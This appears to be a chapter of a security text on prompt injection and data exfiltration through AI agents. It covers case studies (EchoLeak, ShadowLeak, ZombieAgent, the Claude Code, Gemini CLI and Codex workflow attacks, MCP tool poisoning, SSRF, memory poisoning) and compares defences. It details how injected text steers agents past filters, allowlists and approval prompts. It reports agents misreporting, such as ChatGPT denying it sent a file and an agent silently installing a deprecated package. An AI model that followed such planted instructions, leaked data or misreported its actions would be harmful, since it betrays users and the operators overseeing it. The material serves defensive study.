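An office agent might have nine tools. Four read private data (documents, the calendar, customer records and invoices), three read text that outsiders can write (web pages, support tickets and a public forum), and two send data out (email and web forms). An attacker needs one tool from each group, so the agent has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 dangerous combinations. A reviewer who examined the nine tools one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them.

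The options for reducing this number affect the user in different ways:

| Change | Combinations left | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one sending tool | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | One way of sending is gone |
| Remove both sending tools | 0 | The user sends everything by hand |
| Remove all three tools that read outside text | 0 | No web research, and no help with tickets or the forum |
| Remove all four tools that read private data | 0 | The agent knows only what the user types |
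| Ask the user before every send | 24, each with a human check | An interruption for every message |

An attacker needs only one combination that works, so cutting the number from 24 to 12 doesn't halve the risk. Removing a single tool helps if it was the only member of its group, or if the other tools in the group are much harder to misuse. Otherwise the developer has to address every tool in a group.

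The sending tools are the natural group to restrict here, because all 24 combinations use one of two sending tools. But if the user must approve every message and the agent sends 50 a day, the user will sooner or later approve one without reading it. The harness could instead ask for approval only when the session has already used tools from both of the other groups. A message based on the calendar alone would then go out at once, while one written after reading a web page and the customer records would wait for the user.

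That rule has to work whichever tool the agent uses first. The agent might read the planted text and then fetch the private data, or the data might already be in its context when it reads the text. A guard that checks only whether the agent reads private data after untrusted text would miss the second case.

The number of combinations grows quickly. If the user connects an MCP server that adds one tool to each group, the agent has 12 tools and 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Some tools belong to more than one group. A tool that reads mail, for example, exposes the agent to both private data and text from strangers, so an attacker who targets a mail assistant needs only that tool and one that sends mail.

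### Three vendors' agents, tested on the vendors' own code

The password example at the start of this section is a simplified version of a real attack. Elad Meged, who builds agents for automated security testing at Novee Security, presented it and several others at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He had tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged attacked each vendor's own repository in its default configuration, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's settings.

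All three agents ran in automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site. An event such as a new issue (a bug report or request) starts the workflow on a temporary machine that holds secrets, including tokens that let the workflow change the code. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, and nobody is there to approve the agent's calls. Meged says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism. A harness approves a command because it looks safe and publishes the output because that is the default. He says neither decision is wrong alone, but together they are "an exfiltration chain."

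Meged did three rounds of work on Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub workflows. Published notes on his talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, list the rounds in order.

In the first round, the default settings approved certain commands for Git, the program that tracks changes to code. The harness ran 23 checks on the text of each command for characters and patterns that attackers use to insert a second command. But one of the approved Git commands has an option that names a program to run. The name passed the checks as harmless text, so Git ran the program, and the workflow's secrets left the machine. Anthropic responded by removing most of the agent's access to the command line.

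The second round relied on a mismatch between two lists. The harness automatically approved more than 40 read-only commands on one list, and it restricted some of them, named on a shorter list, to the project's own folder. At least one command was on the first list but not the second, so the agent could use it to read any file on the machine. When Meged reported this, Anthropic replied that it fell outside the current threat model and that the restriction had never been a security barrier, but that it would be interested in hearing about a way to steal data. Meged then found a feature that copied every tool result to the workflow's summary page, and used it to publish the secrets. Anthropic closed that output.

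The agent could still read the files, so in the third round Meged needed only another way to send the data out. Claude Code also has a tool for fetching web pages, which skipped the permission prompt for about 98 approved sites so that agents could look up documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often people download it. The choice of pages the agent fetched determined how the public download counts changed, so Meged could read the secret from those counts.

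MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record for CVE-2026-54316, confirms how this last attack works. Claude Code approved the entire site, including pages under an attacker's control. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw, and the record listed no known exploitation when it appeared in June. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* rates the severity 9.1 (critical) under CVSS 3.1 but 6.0 (medium) under CVSS 4.0.

Like Meged, Microsoft's threat researchers found a weakness in Claude Code Action. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the tool could expose workflow secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

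Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Google used it in its own repository to sort new issues, in a mode that approves every tool call automatically. The developers removed the secrets from the agent's process and limited the agent to a short list of commands. But the agent's process could still read the secrets from its parent process, and the harness didn't enforce the list when a command ran. According to the notes on the talk, a stranger could have gained write access to a popular repository, with more than 100,000 GitHub stars, by filing a single issue.

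Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. It covers the unenforced command list and a separate fault, in which Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in when it ran without a user. If the folder came from a stranger's pull request, settings hidden in it could make the machine run the stranger's code. Google now requires workflows to state that they trust the folder, and version 0.39.1 enforces the command list even in the automatic mode. The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the identifier the advisory later received, CVE-2026-12537.

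The weakness in OpenAI's repository came from two stages of one workflow sharing a folder. In the first stage, the coding agent Codex read a new issue and classified it. Ordinary code then checked the classification, and in the second stage Codex applied a label using a GitHub token. Whenever Codex starts, it follows instructions in a file called AGENTS.md. An attacker's issue could lead the first stage to write that file while still producing a valid classification. The check passed, and the second stage followed the attacker's instructions with access to the token.

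OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the code, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to its protected files. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the researchers warned other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Those organisations would have to separate the stages themselves, because OpenAI can't rewrite their workflows.

### One cause or several?

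Meged sees the same mistake in all three products. One part of the harness labels something as safe, and a later part relies on that label in a situation where it no longer holds. For example, a read-only command is no longer safe if the next step publishes its output, and a website approved as a source of documentation is not safe if attackers can publish there too. He proposes that the harness check trust again when it uses the result. He also suggests that teams running such agents trace where each output goes next and what privileges the next step runs with.

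The pattern is clearest in OpenAI's workflow and in Anthropic's second round, where every step worked as intended and the harm came from the connection between them. Other findings look more like ordinary errors. Google offered a setting that restricted commands but ignored it in one mode, and a change to Gemini CLI alone fixed this. Anthropic's second round also involved errors, however. The summary page published results as designed, but the attack also depended on the reading command missing from the second list, a fault in one component, and on a trick that got the path to the secrets past a validation check. So "one shared cause" slightly oversimplifies the findings, although the errors did so much damage because these agents combined secrets, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

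Anthropic's patches show why the distinction matters. The second and third attacks both depended on the agent's ability to read files outside the project. Each time, Anthropic blocked the route used to send data out but left the agent able to read those files. This is like removing one of the office agent's sending tools while leaving another available. Meged says each patch also showed him where the new boundary was, and so where to look next.

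He told Help Net Security that the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy", that each one closed the specific hole, and that the attacks became harder to detect in every round. Anthropic paid a bounty each time, which he considers the right decision, and he says the company treated his team well. He criticizes paying per bypass. A vendor can pay generously for each report and treat it as a separate, finished matter, which he thinks gives the false impression that the underlying exposure is gone. He prefers the approach of Google, which identified the structural problem by presenting its change as an update to the trust model.

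Meged's point about the record seems right, although he works for a company that sells security testing and a finding about the whole industry is good publicity for it. CVE-2026-54316 describes one website on one list, and a reader would not learn from it that the same ability to read files had already leaked secrets by another route. Paying for each bypass is only part of the explanation for small patches. Google's broader change broke existing workflows, and the company warns in its advisory that some may fail silently until their owners update the settings. Small patches spare customers that trouble, so a vendor would have a reason to prefer them even if it paid no bounties.

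## Network access as a way in and a way out

An agent's network access creates two risks. The outbound risk is that private data leaks to someone who shouldn't have it. The inbound risk is that an outsider uses the agent's tools to reach machines they can't contact directly, such as a payroll system on a company's internal network. A control for one risk may not protect against the other. For example, a rule that only blocks unknown websites would still let the agent contact the payroll system.

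### How data gets out

In most published leaks, a web address carries the data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full address it requests, and that websites commonly log these addresses. An attacker who runs a website can therefore plant instructions for an agent to open an address on that site with, say, a customer's name added to the end. The name appears in the site's log even if the page doesn't exist.

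An agent with a browsing tool can make this request directly. Other agents can write the address into an answer, and the user or other software then makes the request. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Text in a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data out. Microsoft learned of the problem in February 2024 and fixed it that July. Amazon closed the same channel in its business assistant, Q, by no longer displaying links.

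Images remove the need for a click because the browser fetches them to display them. Link previews do the same, since chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any address in a message to show its title. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that these fetches could leak data from a chatbot's answer. Developers can turn previews off for the messages their software posts to Slack, but they have to know to do it. The security company PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw is exposed to this leak by default when used through the messaging app Telegram.

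An agent can also leak data without sending a request to an attacker's site. If it can write to a calendar, a support ticket or a shared document, anyone with read access can see what it writes there. An attacker can also use a permitted website if the site accepts uploads from the public or forwards requests to other sites. Meged's third attack on Claude Code used Hugging Face download counts as a channel of this type.

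Cutting the agent off from the internet usually leaves some of these channels open, because the block applies only to the machine where the agent's code runs. It doesn't stop the user's browser from requesting an image or the chat company's servers from requesting a preview. The calendar also has to stay reachable because the agent needs it for its work.

Even on the agent's own machine, the block may be incomplete. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code, but the sandbox could still look up names in the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into a numeric address. A lookup can pass through several servers to one that the name's owner controls, so data placed in the name reaches that owner.

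The attack worked only if the user pasted in a malicious prompt or opened a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. In the demonstration, a "personal doctor" sent a patient's name and medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked, ChatGPT answered that it hadn't sent the file anywhere. The same lookups could also carry commands into the sandbox. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

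### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send out private data. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attack had to get past several safeguards, which Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes in order:

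1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It passed the email, which read like instructions to an employee and never mentioned AI.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed the email and put sensitive information into the address of an image.
3. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the plain-text notation it uses for formatting.
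4. The browser loaded images only from approved domains. One of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so Teams passed the request, including the data, to the attacker's server.

"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. They did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but the researchers made this likely by covering many everyday office topics in one long message.

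Ravia considers the second step the central fault and calls it an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation directed the model to data inside it. This is an architectural weakness, while the gap in the link filter is closer to a coding error. The approved Teams domain is somewhere between the two, because the browser policy and the Teams service each worked as intended but together let data out to any address.

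Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness. It also reports that Microsoft now strips the overlooked kind of link from outside content and offers options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Using these options does more to address the scope violation than stripping links, but may cause Copilot to miss a customer's email that the employee needs.

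Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That seems too strong, since nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a victim, and the 2024 attack on Copilot could also take data from an inbox. EchoLeak's main advance over the earlier attack was that the user didn't have to click anything.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

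In EchoLeak, the data left through the user's browser, where a company has some chance of noticing it. The security company Radware found a leak in ChatGPT that bypassed the browser. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report, and users can connect it to their Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to a website. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the agent sent the data to the website from OpenAI's servers.

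The company's firewall and the monitoring software on its laptops therefore had nothing to detect. OpenAI already limited which domains ChatGPT could load images from, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the browsing tool, which was a more direct channel.

The agent refused the first, blunter versions of the email. The attack became reliable once the email got the model to encode the personal data before adding it to the address. Radware believes later checks then treated the data as a harmless string. It reports success in 100% of repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. Radware disclosed the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and marked it resolved on 3 September.

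OpenAI also introduced a rule that ChatGPT may open an address only exactly as it received it. A model that can't change an address can't write data into it. But later that September, Radware reported a way around the rule, which its *ZombieAgent* describes. The email supplied a prepared address for each letter and digit. The agent opened these addresses in the order that spelled out the private data, and the attacker read the data from the order of the visits.

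The rule couldn't close the channel because an agent that can choose among N addresses can still convey up to log₂ N bits per visit. With one address for each of 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, N is 37, which gives about 5.2 bits per visit, and a 16-digit card number takes 16 visits. Even two addresses could send any data, but more slowly. The rule reduced how much each request could carry, but data can still leak as long as it affects which address the agent opens and an attacker can see the choice.

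ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory, which keeps information about the user from one chat to the next. OpenAI had anticipated this risk and prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connector, such as the link to Gmail. It also prevented ChatGPT from opening an attacker's address stored in memory. Radware found that a chat could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards.

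A file shared with ChatGPT could also change its memory. The researchers used such a file to store a rule telling ChatGPT to read a particular email and follow its instructions before answering any message. The addresses could stay in the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory didn't prevent the leak. The leak continued in new chats, although the user had shared the file only once. In another test, the researchers altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. No outbound control would have prevented that harm, since no data had to leave.

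The company that handles reports for OpenAI reproduced the attack within four days, but OpenAI did not release a fix until 16 December, 81 days after the first report. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that there was no explanation of how the fix worked.

OpenAI has since described a safeguard called Safe Url in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. It is meant to detect when something the assistant learned in a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Checking what information a request would send is better than checking the form of the address, though detection is harder when the information is encoded in a sequence of visits.

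Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests also stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. According to the post, this would probably hinder attacks that use prepared addresses but still allow limited leaks. The post also warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the safeguard and may leave it out of their products.

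### A leak through the calendar

In January 2026, The Hacker News reported on a leak through Google Calendar that didn't require the assistant to contact an attacker's website. Researchers at Miggo Security sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions for Google's assistant, Gemini, in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation, created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings in the event's description, while giving the user a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that summary.

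A firewall would have had nothing suspicious to block, because reading the calendar and creating events were both normal functions of Gemini. The fault was that a stranger's text could make Gemini copy private details to a place the stranger could read. Google has fixed the problem, but the report doesn't include details of the fix. Asking the user to confirm each new event would help only if the request showed the full description and who could see it. Praetorian, a security company that The Hacker News quotes on a separate weakness, says more generally that any field, log or file an assistant can write to may become a way out for data.

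### Making a tool fetch from inside

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a much older web weakness, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Suppose a company runs an MCP server on its internal network, with a tool that fetches documents. An attacker plants text that leads the model to call the tool with the address `http://payroll.internal/`. The attacker can't reach that address from outside, but the MCP server can, and the payroll system may accept the request because it comes from a machine it trusts. The MCP server is the confused deputy here, because it uses its own access on the attacker's behalf. It returns the page to the model, and the attacker can then collect it through any open outbound channel.

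The server can defend against this by rejecting internal addresses, but checking the text of an address isn't enough. An ordinary-looking domain name can point to an internal machine, and a public page can redirect the server to one. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain name points to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the server connects. The server therefore has to check the IP address it is about to connect to, and check again after every redirect.

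Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argued in May 2026 that this flaw was structural in MCP servers, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. In October, he said that five organisations had fixed it after his reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, gives the details:

- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases didn't check target addresses or restrict redirects. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a severity of 8.0 and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding.
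- JPMorgan Chase had a server with two fetching tools. One checked each domain against a list, while the other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.
- Weaviate, which makes database software, restricted the relevant settings in its Google module to Google's own hosts.
- France's digital directorate, DINUM, fixed its server for the national open-data platform, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed a server too.

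Google's public advisory confirms the Google case and credits Mohiuddin. The other cases rest largely on his own account. He also says that five servers run by the US federal government still have unresolved findings.

Five separate fixes show that unrelated teams make the same mistake, but they don't establish how common it is, because Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw and it is unclear how many servers he examined in total. Other findings support his. For example, Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* discusses SSRF in Microsoft's document converter, MarkItDown. The Hacker News also mentions a test of five coding agents, which were good at avoiding database injection but had trouble avoiding SSRF. Developers who let an agent write their MCP server may therefore end up with the same flaw.

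Each case is a coding error, since changing a server's code fixes the problem in that server. The problem could still be called "structural" because MCP makes the error easy to repeat. A model fills in the address, and each team has to write its own check. The MCP specification requires servers to validate tool inputs, so Mohiuddin goes too far when he claims that it has no binding security requirements in his draft guidance, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026, listed under Syed). But a developer could technically satisfy that requirement by checking that an address is well formed, without checking where it leads.

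### Comparing the controls

Egress controls restrict how data can leave the system an agent runs in. The main options cover different channels:

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No network for the agent's code | Direct requests to outside sites | Images and previews that other software fetches; writes through tools outside the sandbox; DNS lookups, unless the operator blocks them too |
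| An allowlist of domains | Direct requests to an attacker's own site | Permitted sites that forward requests, accept uploads or publish activity |
| A proxy that checks destination and content | Unsafe redirects; private data in a recognisable form | Encoded data; data conveyed by the choice of address; traffic that takes another path |
| Separate credentials per destination | Use of one service's token at another service | Data the agent has already read and can post with a valid account |

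Cutting off the network suits an agent that only edits local files, but it would make Deep Research useless. An operator who isolates an agent also has to test the isolation by trying to break it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents meant to be isolated had reached outside systems during testing.

One poorly controlled service can make an entire allowlist unsafe. The EchoLeak attack got through an allowlist made up largely of Microsoft's own domains. A narrower rule could permit particular pages and actions instead of a whole domain. For example, it could let a coding agent download packages from a site but not upload them. Even then, the agent could leak information through its downloads if outsiders can see them.

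A proxy is a separate program that all the agent's requests must pass through. It can apply the SSRF checks in one place, so each tool's developer doesn't have to rewrite them. It is less reliable at detecting private data in the requests, because the data can be encoded, as it was in ShadowLeak. A stricter proxy could refuse any address that the agent composed after reading private data, but it would also block many ordinary searches.

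A list of permitted domains can't stop an agent from uploading files to an attacker's account on a permitted service, but separate credentials can help. Suppose a company lets its agent use a file-storage service, and an attacker plants text containing a key to the attacker's own account on that service. If the proxy removes any key the agent supplies and adds the company's key, the file goes to the company's account instead. The agent never needs to hold the company's key, so it can't leak it. Swapping keys doesn't help if the company's account can publish files for anyone to read.

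To reduce inbound risk, Bishop Fox recommends segmenting the network as well as checking destinations. It would put the document-fetching server in a part of the network with no route to payroll, so that a missed check in the server's code wouldn't expose the payroll system.

The controls a company can apply depend on where the agent runs. A company that hosts its own agent can use all of them, but one whose staff use ChatGPT can't put its own proxy between Deep Research and the web, because those requests start on OpenAI's servers. It has to rely on OpenAI's restrictions or limit which mailboxes and files its staff may connect to ChatGPT.

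## Tools, memories and approvals that are trusted once and not checked again

DNS rebinding exploits the gap between when a server checks an address and when it connects to it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program relies on a check that was correct when it was made but no longer is. The gap often lasts milliseconds in ordinary software, but in an agent it can last weeks or months, because a user approves a tool once and keeps it, and a note the agent saved in March may go back into the model's context in June.

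Sometimes a tool, memory or approved command stays the same and only its surroundings change. For example, Claude Code approved a command because it only read files, and a later step then published the output. Whether the item or its surroundings changed, the harness has to check again at the moment of use, or make sure the item it uses is exactly what someone checked.

### Tool descriptions

The tool descriptions that MCP servers supply go into the model's context, so whoever writes one can give the model instructions before the agent has called a tool. The security company Invariant Labs named this "tool poisoning" in April 2025. In its demonstration, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's machine and pass their contents in an extra argument. The approval window showed the user only a simplified view of the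 call.

Invariant Labs also showed that the attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. All the tool descriptions share one context, so a malicious server's description can change how the model uses a trusted mail tool, for instance by redirecting messages. A server can also show a harmless description when the user approves it and change it later.

MCP has changed a good deal since then, but none of the major changes that the Agentic AI Foundation lists for the July 2026 version ensures that the tool description the model reads is the one the user approved. The listed changes include stricter authorization for servers reached over HTTP and a newer standard for argument schemas. The release also deprecates Sampling, which lets a server send its own prompts to the user's model, though existing software can still use it for now.

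Other developers have built that check outside the protocol. Trail of Bits, a security company, released a wrapper that defends against injection through tool descriptions. The PyPI page for mcpseal describes a simpler method. The program computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) of every tool definition. It then sits between the client and the servers and recomputes the hash each time a server sends a definition. If the hashes differ, it blocks the definition and shows the user the old and new text.

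Checking a tool's description against a hash saved at approval stops the description from changing unnoticed, but a description that was malicious from the start will still match. Somebody still has to read the full text before approving it. The hash also doesn't cover the code behind the description, which the operator of a remote server can change at any time.

### Limits that exist only in the description

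A tool's description can be wrong about the code even when the developer wrote it in good faith. Suppose a file tool is described as opening files "within the workspace" but opens any path it receives. The user approves the tool because of that description, and the harness checks only that the path is a string.

In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in public MCP servers. Their paper is the source of the figure in Divya's *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (2026). They started from a catalogue of 13,875 records and kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. Many of these servers wouldn't start or needed an account with an outside service, which left 273 where at least one tool could complete a call.

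ToFu tests tools by fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs to see what goes wrong. A fuzzer normally looks for crashes, but a tool that opens a forbidden file and returns its contents hasn't crashed. ToFu therefore uses the tool's own description to work out what should count as a failure:

1. A language model reads the description and selects suitable checks from a prepared set of 74. For a path, one check is that the file lies inside the permitted folder.
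2. The model writes a first batch of hostile inputs in the format the tool accepts.
3. Ordinary code varies the inputs for a minute per tool, and for much longer on 34 of the servers. It watches which files and addresses the tool uses, where it can, or whether the tool accepts an input it should refuse.

The model does not determine whether a tool has failed. In one case, a tool described as taking screenshots of web pages also accepted addresses of files on the server's own disk and returned images of their contents, and every such call appeared successful.

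ToFu flagged 508 candidates. The researchers reproduced them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers. The kinds of bug differ a lot in seriousness:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Returns hostile input without neutralising it, which matters mainly if a browser displays the result | 115 |
| Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
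| Lets an attacker forge entries in a log | 58 |
| Connects to addresses it should refuse (SSRF) | 7 |
| Sends out sensitive data | 5 |
| Runs an attacker's commands | 3 |
| Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

Over two thirds of the bugs are in the first and third rows, so "253 vulnerabilities" sounds worse than it is. The test found bugs in 118 of 273 servers, but this doesn't mean that 43% of all MCP servers have them, because the test mostly couldn't reach servers that need a login. Still, a file bug did cause damage during the tests, when one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine.

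Ananto and colleagues give no disclosure outcome for the 253 bugs, even though the paper names several affected servers and describes the screenshot bug in detail. The one report they mention went to LangGraph's maintainers and concerned a different problem. They had asked a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. The model declined at first but produced the call after a second request, and LangGraph ran it immediately. The tools were harmless dummies and the model was small, but the researchers reproduced the behaviour in six frameworks. This is the same missing per-call authorization that Mellafe Zuvic found in LangChain.

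If a limit exists only in words, the tool should be changed to enforce it on every call. Just before opening a file, a file tool should work out where the path leads, following any links, and check that the location is inside the permitted folder.

### Packages that change, and packages that never will

An MCP server on the user's own machine is usually a package from a public registry. A launcher such as npx or uvx reads one line in a settings file, then downloads and starts the package. If that line doesn't name a version, the code can change between sessions. In *Pin your MCP server versions*, Chi advises naming an exact version and calls this "the entire fix".

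Pinning a package to one version doesn't necessarily pin the other packages it installs. *Defense in Depth*, from bernat.tech, gives the example of Flask, a popular Python package for building websites. A developer who installs Flask gets seven packages, and the versions of the other six could still change after Flask's is pinned.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes measurements that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight made in his company's lab. One MCP server with a fixed version ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, while its settings stayed the same. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption. The MCP servers on the same workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a malicious update to any of those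 packages would have run with a lot of access.

The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool* explains that a good lock file also records a hash of each package's contents, so nobody can swap the contents and keep the version number. But the launcher ignored the lock file and resolved the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found a similar problem in the recommended installation of 23 of them. Lagermann notified the maintainers or the services that distribute the servers. One vendor is repackaging its server, and a company that hosts an exchange for agents now checks submissions for the problem.

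Corelight also tried the remedy on five servers. It installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages never changed. However, frozen code gets old. In one server, 40 packages were already behind the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked every night for known vulnerabilities.

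Glow Labs, the research group of another security company, reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions and found the opposite problem, which Help Net Security describes in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*. When a developer asked for a GitHub server, for example, an agent installed Anthropic's old reference server from an archived repository, although GitHub maintains its own. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the old name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

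Glow Labs based the 98% figure only on sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so it describes where the name came from, not how often agents make this mistake. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of sessions, but it reports that the old packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Even allowing for automated builds, some people are clearly still using them.

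Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a browser. Planted text can make the server start any program on the machine instead of the browser, so permission to browse the web also lets the agent run commands. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope, replying that they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it. They said they would look into marking the package as deprecated. No one has yet seen an attacker use the flaw.

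A deprecation notice may not help much. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user. The owners can't simply remove the package either, because the npm registry lets an owner withdraw one only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, among other conditions, and the old GitHub server had 185,239.

Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow points out that only a fix from the package's owners would protect people who keep using these servers. He also suggests that harness makers could refuse deprecated packages or at least warn the user, including about packages already installed. That seems the most practical option, since ordinary code can act on a deprecation notice even when a model does not. Freezing versions alone would not help here, because even a perfect lock file for an archived server preserves its flaws.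 The operator has to record exactly what runs and make somebody responsible for deciding when to replace it.

### Saved settings and memories

Agents also write files that they or their harness read later. A stranger's text may have led the agent to write such a file, but in the next session the agent or harness trusts the file because of where it is stored.

Kiro, AWS's code editor with a built-in agent, had this weakness before version 0.11. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), an attacker's instructions could make Kiro's file-writing tool change files that the editor acts on, such as a list of tasks that run when someone opens the folder. The attacker's tasks might therefore run days after the agent read the instructions, when the developer next opened the project.

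An attacker can also supply the file ready-made. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) describes an earlier weakness in which just opening a malicious project folder ran code. Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding assistant, had a similar fault. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that Amazon now requires the user's approval before any MCP server starts, and limits which environment variables the server can read. The same audit found that the assistant didn't check for symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, so a path inside the project could lead to a file anywhere on the machine.

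People open a folder to look at the code in it, but these products treated opening it as trust in whatever the folder's author had written. A safer harness would keep files that can start programs out of the agent's reach. It would also store a hash of the settings the user approved and ask for approval again if they change.

Memory is harder to protect because its contents are ordinary sentences. Suppose an attacker writes on a web page that the user's accountant has a new email address, and an assistant reads the page and saves the address to memory. Three weeks later, in a new session, the user asks the assistant to send the accountant a tax file. The only text from the attacker in that session is one line of memory, which looks just like the facts the user supplied. Radware's ZombieAgent attack used ChatGPT's memory in much the same way.

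Saved memories create a gap in Meta's Rule of Two, which accepts a new session with an empty context window as a fresh start. If the harness loads memories into the new session, the context isn't empty. A harness could close the gap by recording where each memory came from. A session that loads a memory taken from a web page would then count as having read untrusted text, with the same restrictions on sending. But if the harness loads every memory every time, one memory from a web page would restrict every later session. It would be better to load these memories only when a task needs them, or to show the user the exact sentence before saving it.

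### Approving one thing and authorizing another

Many products rely on the user to catch what the other checks miss. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, describes an attack on Kiro that could succeed even if the user read every question carefully. She found it together with Eran Segal of Kodem Security:

1. The developer asks Kiro to read a documentation page. Kiro asks for permission to fetch the page, and the developer agrees.
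2. The page contains text that is invisible to a person but not to the model. It tells the model to add a new MCP server to Kiro's settings.
3. Kiro changes the settings file without asking.
4. Kiro reloads the settings and starts the new server, which is a command of the attacker's choice running with the developer's privileges.

The developer approved only fetching a page. In some cases Kiro warned that the settings had changed and asked for approval, but it reloaded them whatever the user answered.

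The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. However, the user in the demonstration asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. That is a normal request for a setup guide, but it probably made the model more likely to comply than a request for a summary would have.

Fishbein and Segal reported the problem in February 2026. On 3 April AWS told them that the latest release contained a fix, but didn't name the version. Fishbein and Segal confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe. AWS had not issued a CVE for the problem when Fishbein published in July. CVE-2026-10591 covers the same kind of fault in the same product, but AWS credits it to Cymulate and gives a different file as its example. Kiro users couldn't learn from the bulletin for that CVE that the MCP settings had been exposed too.

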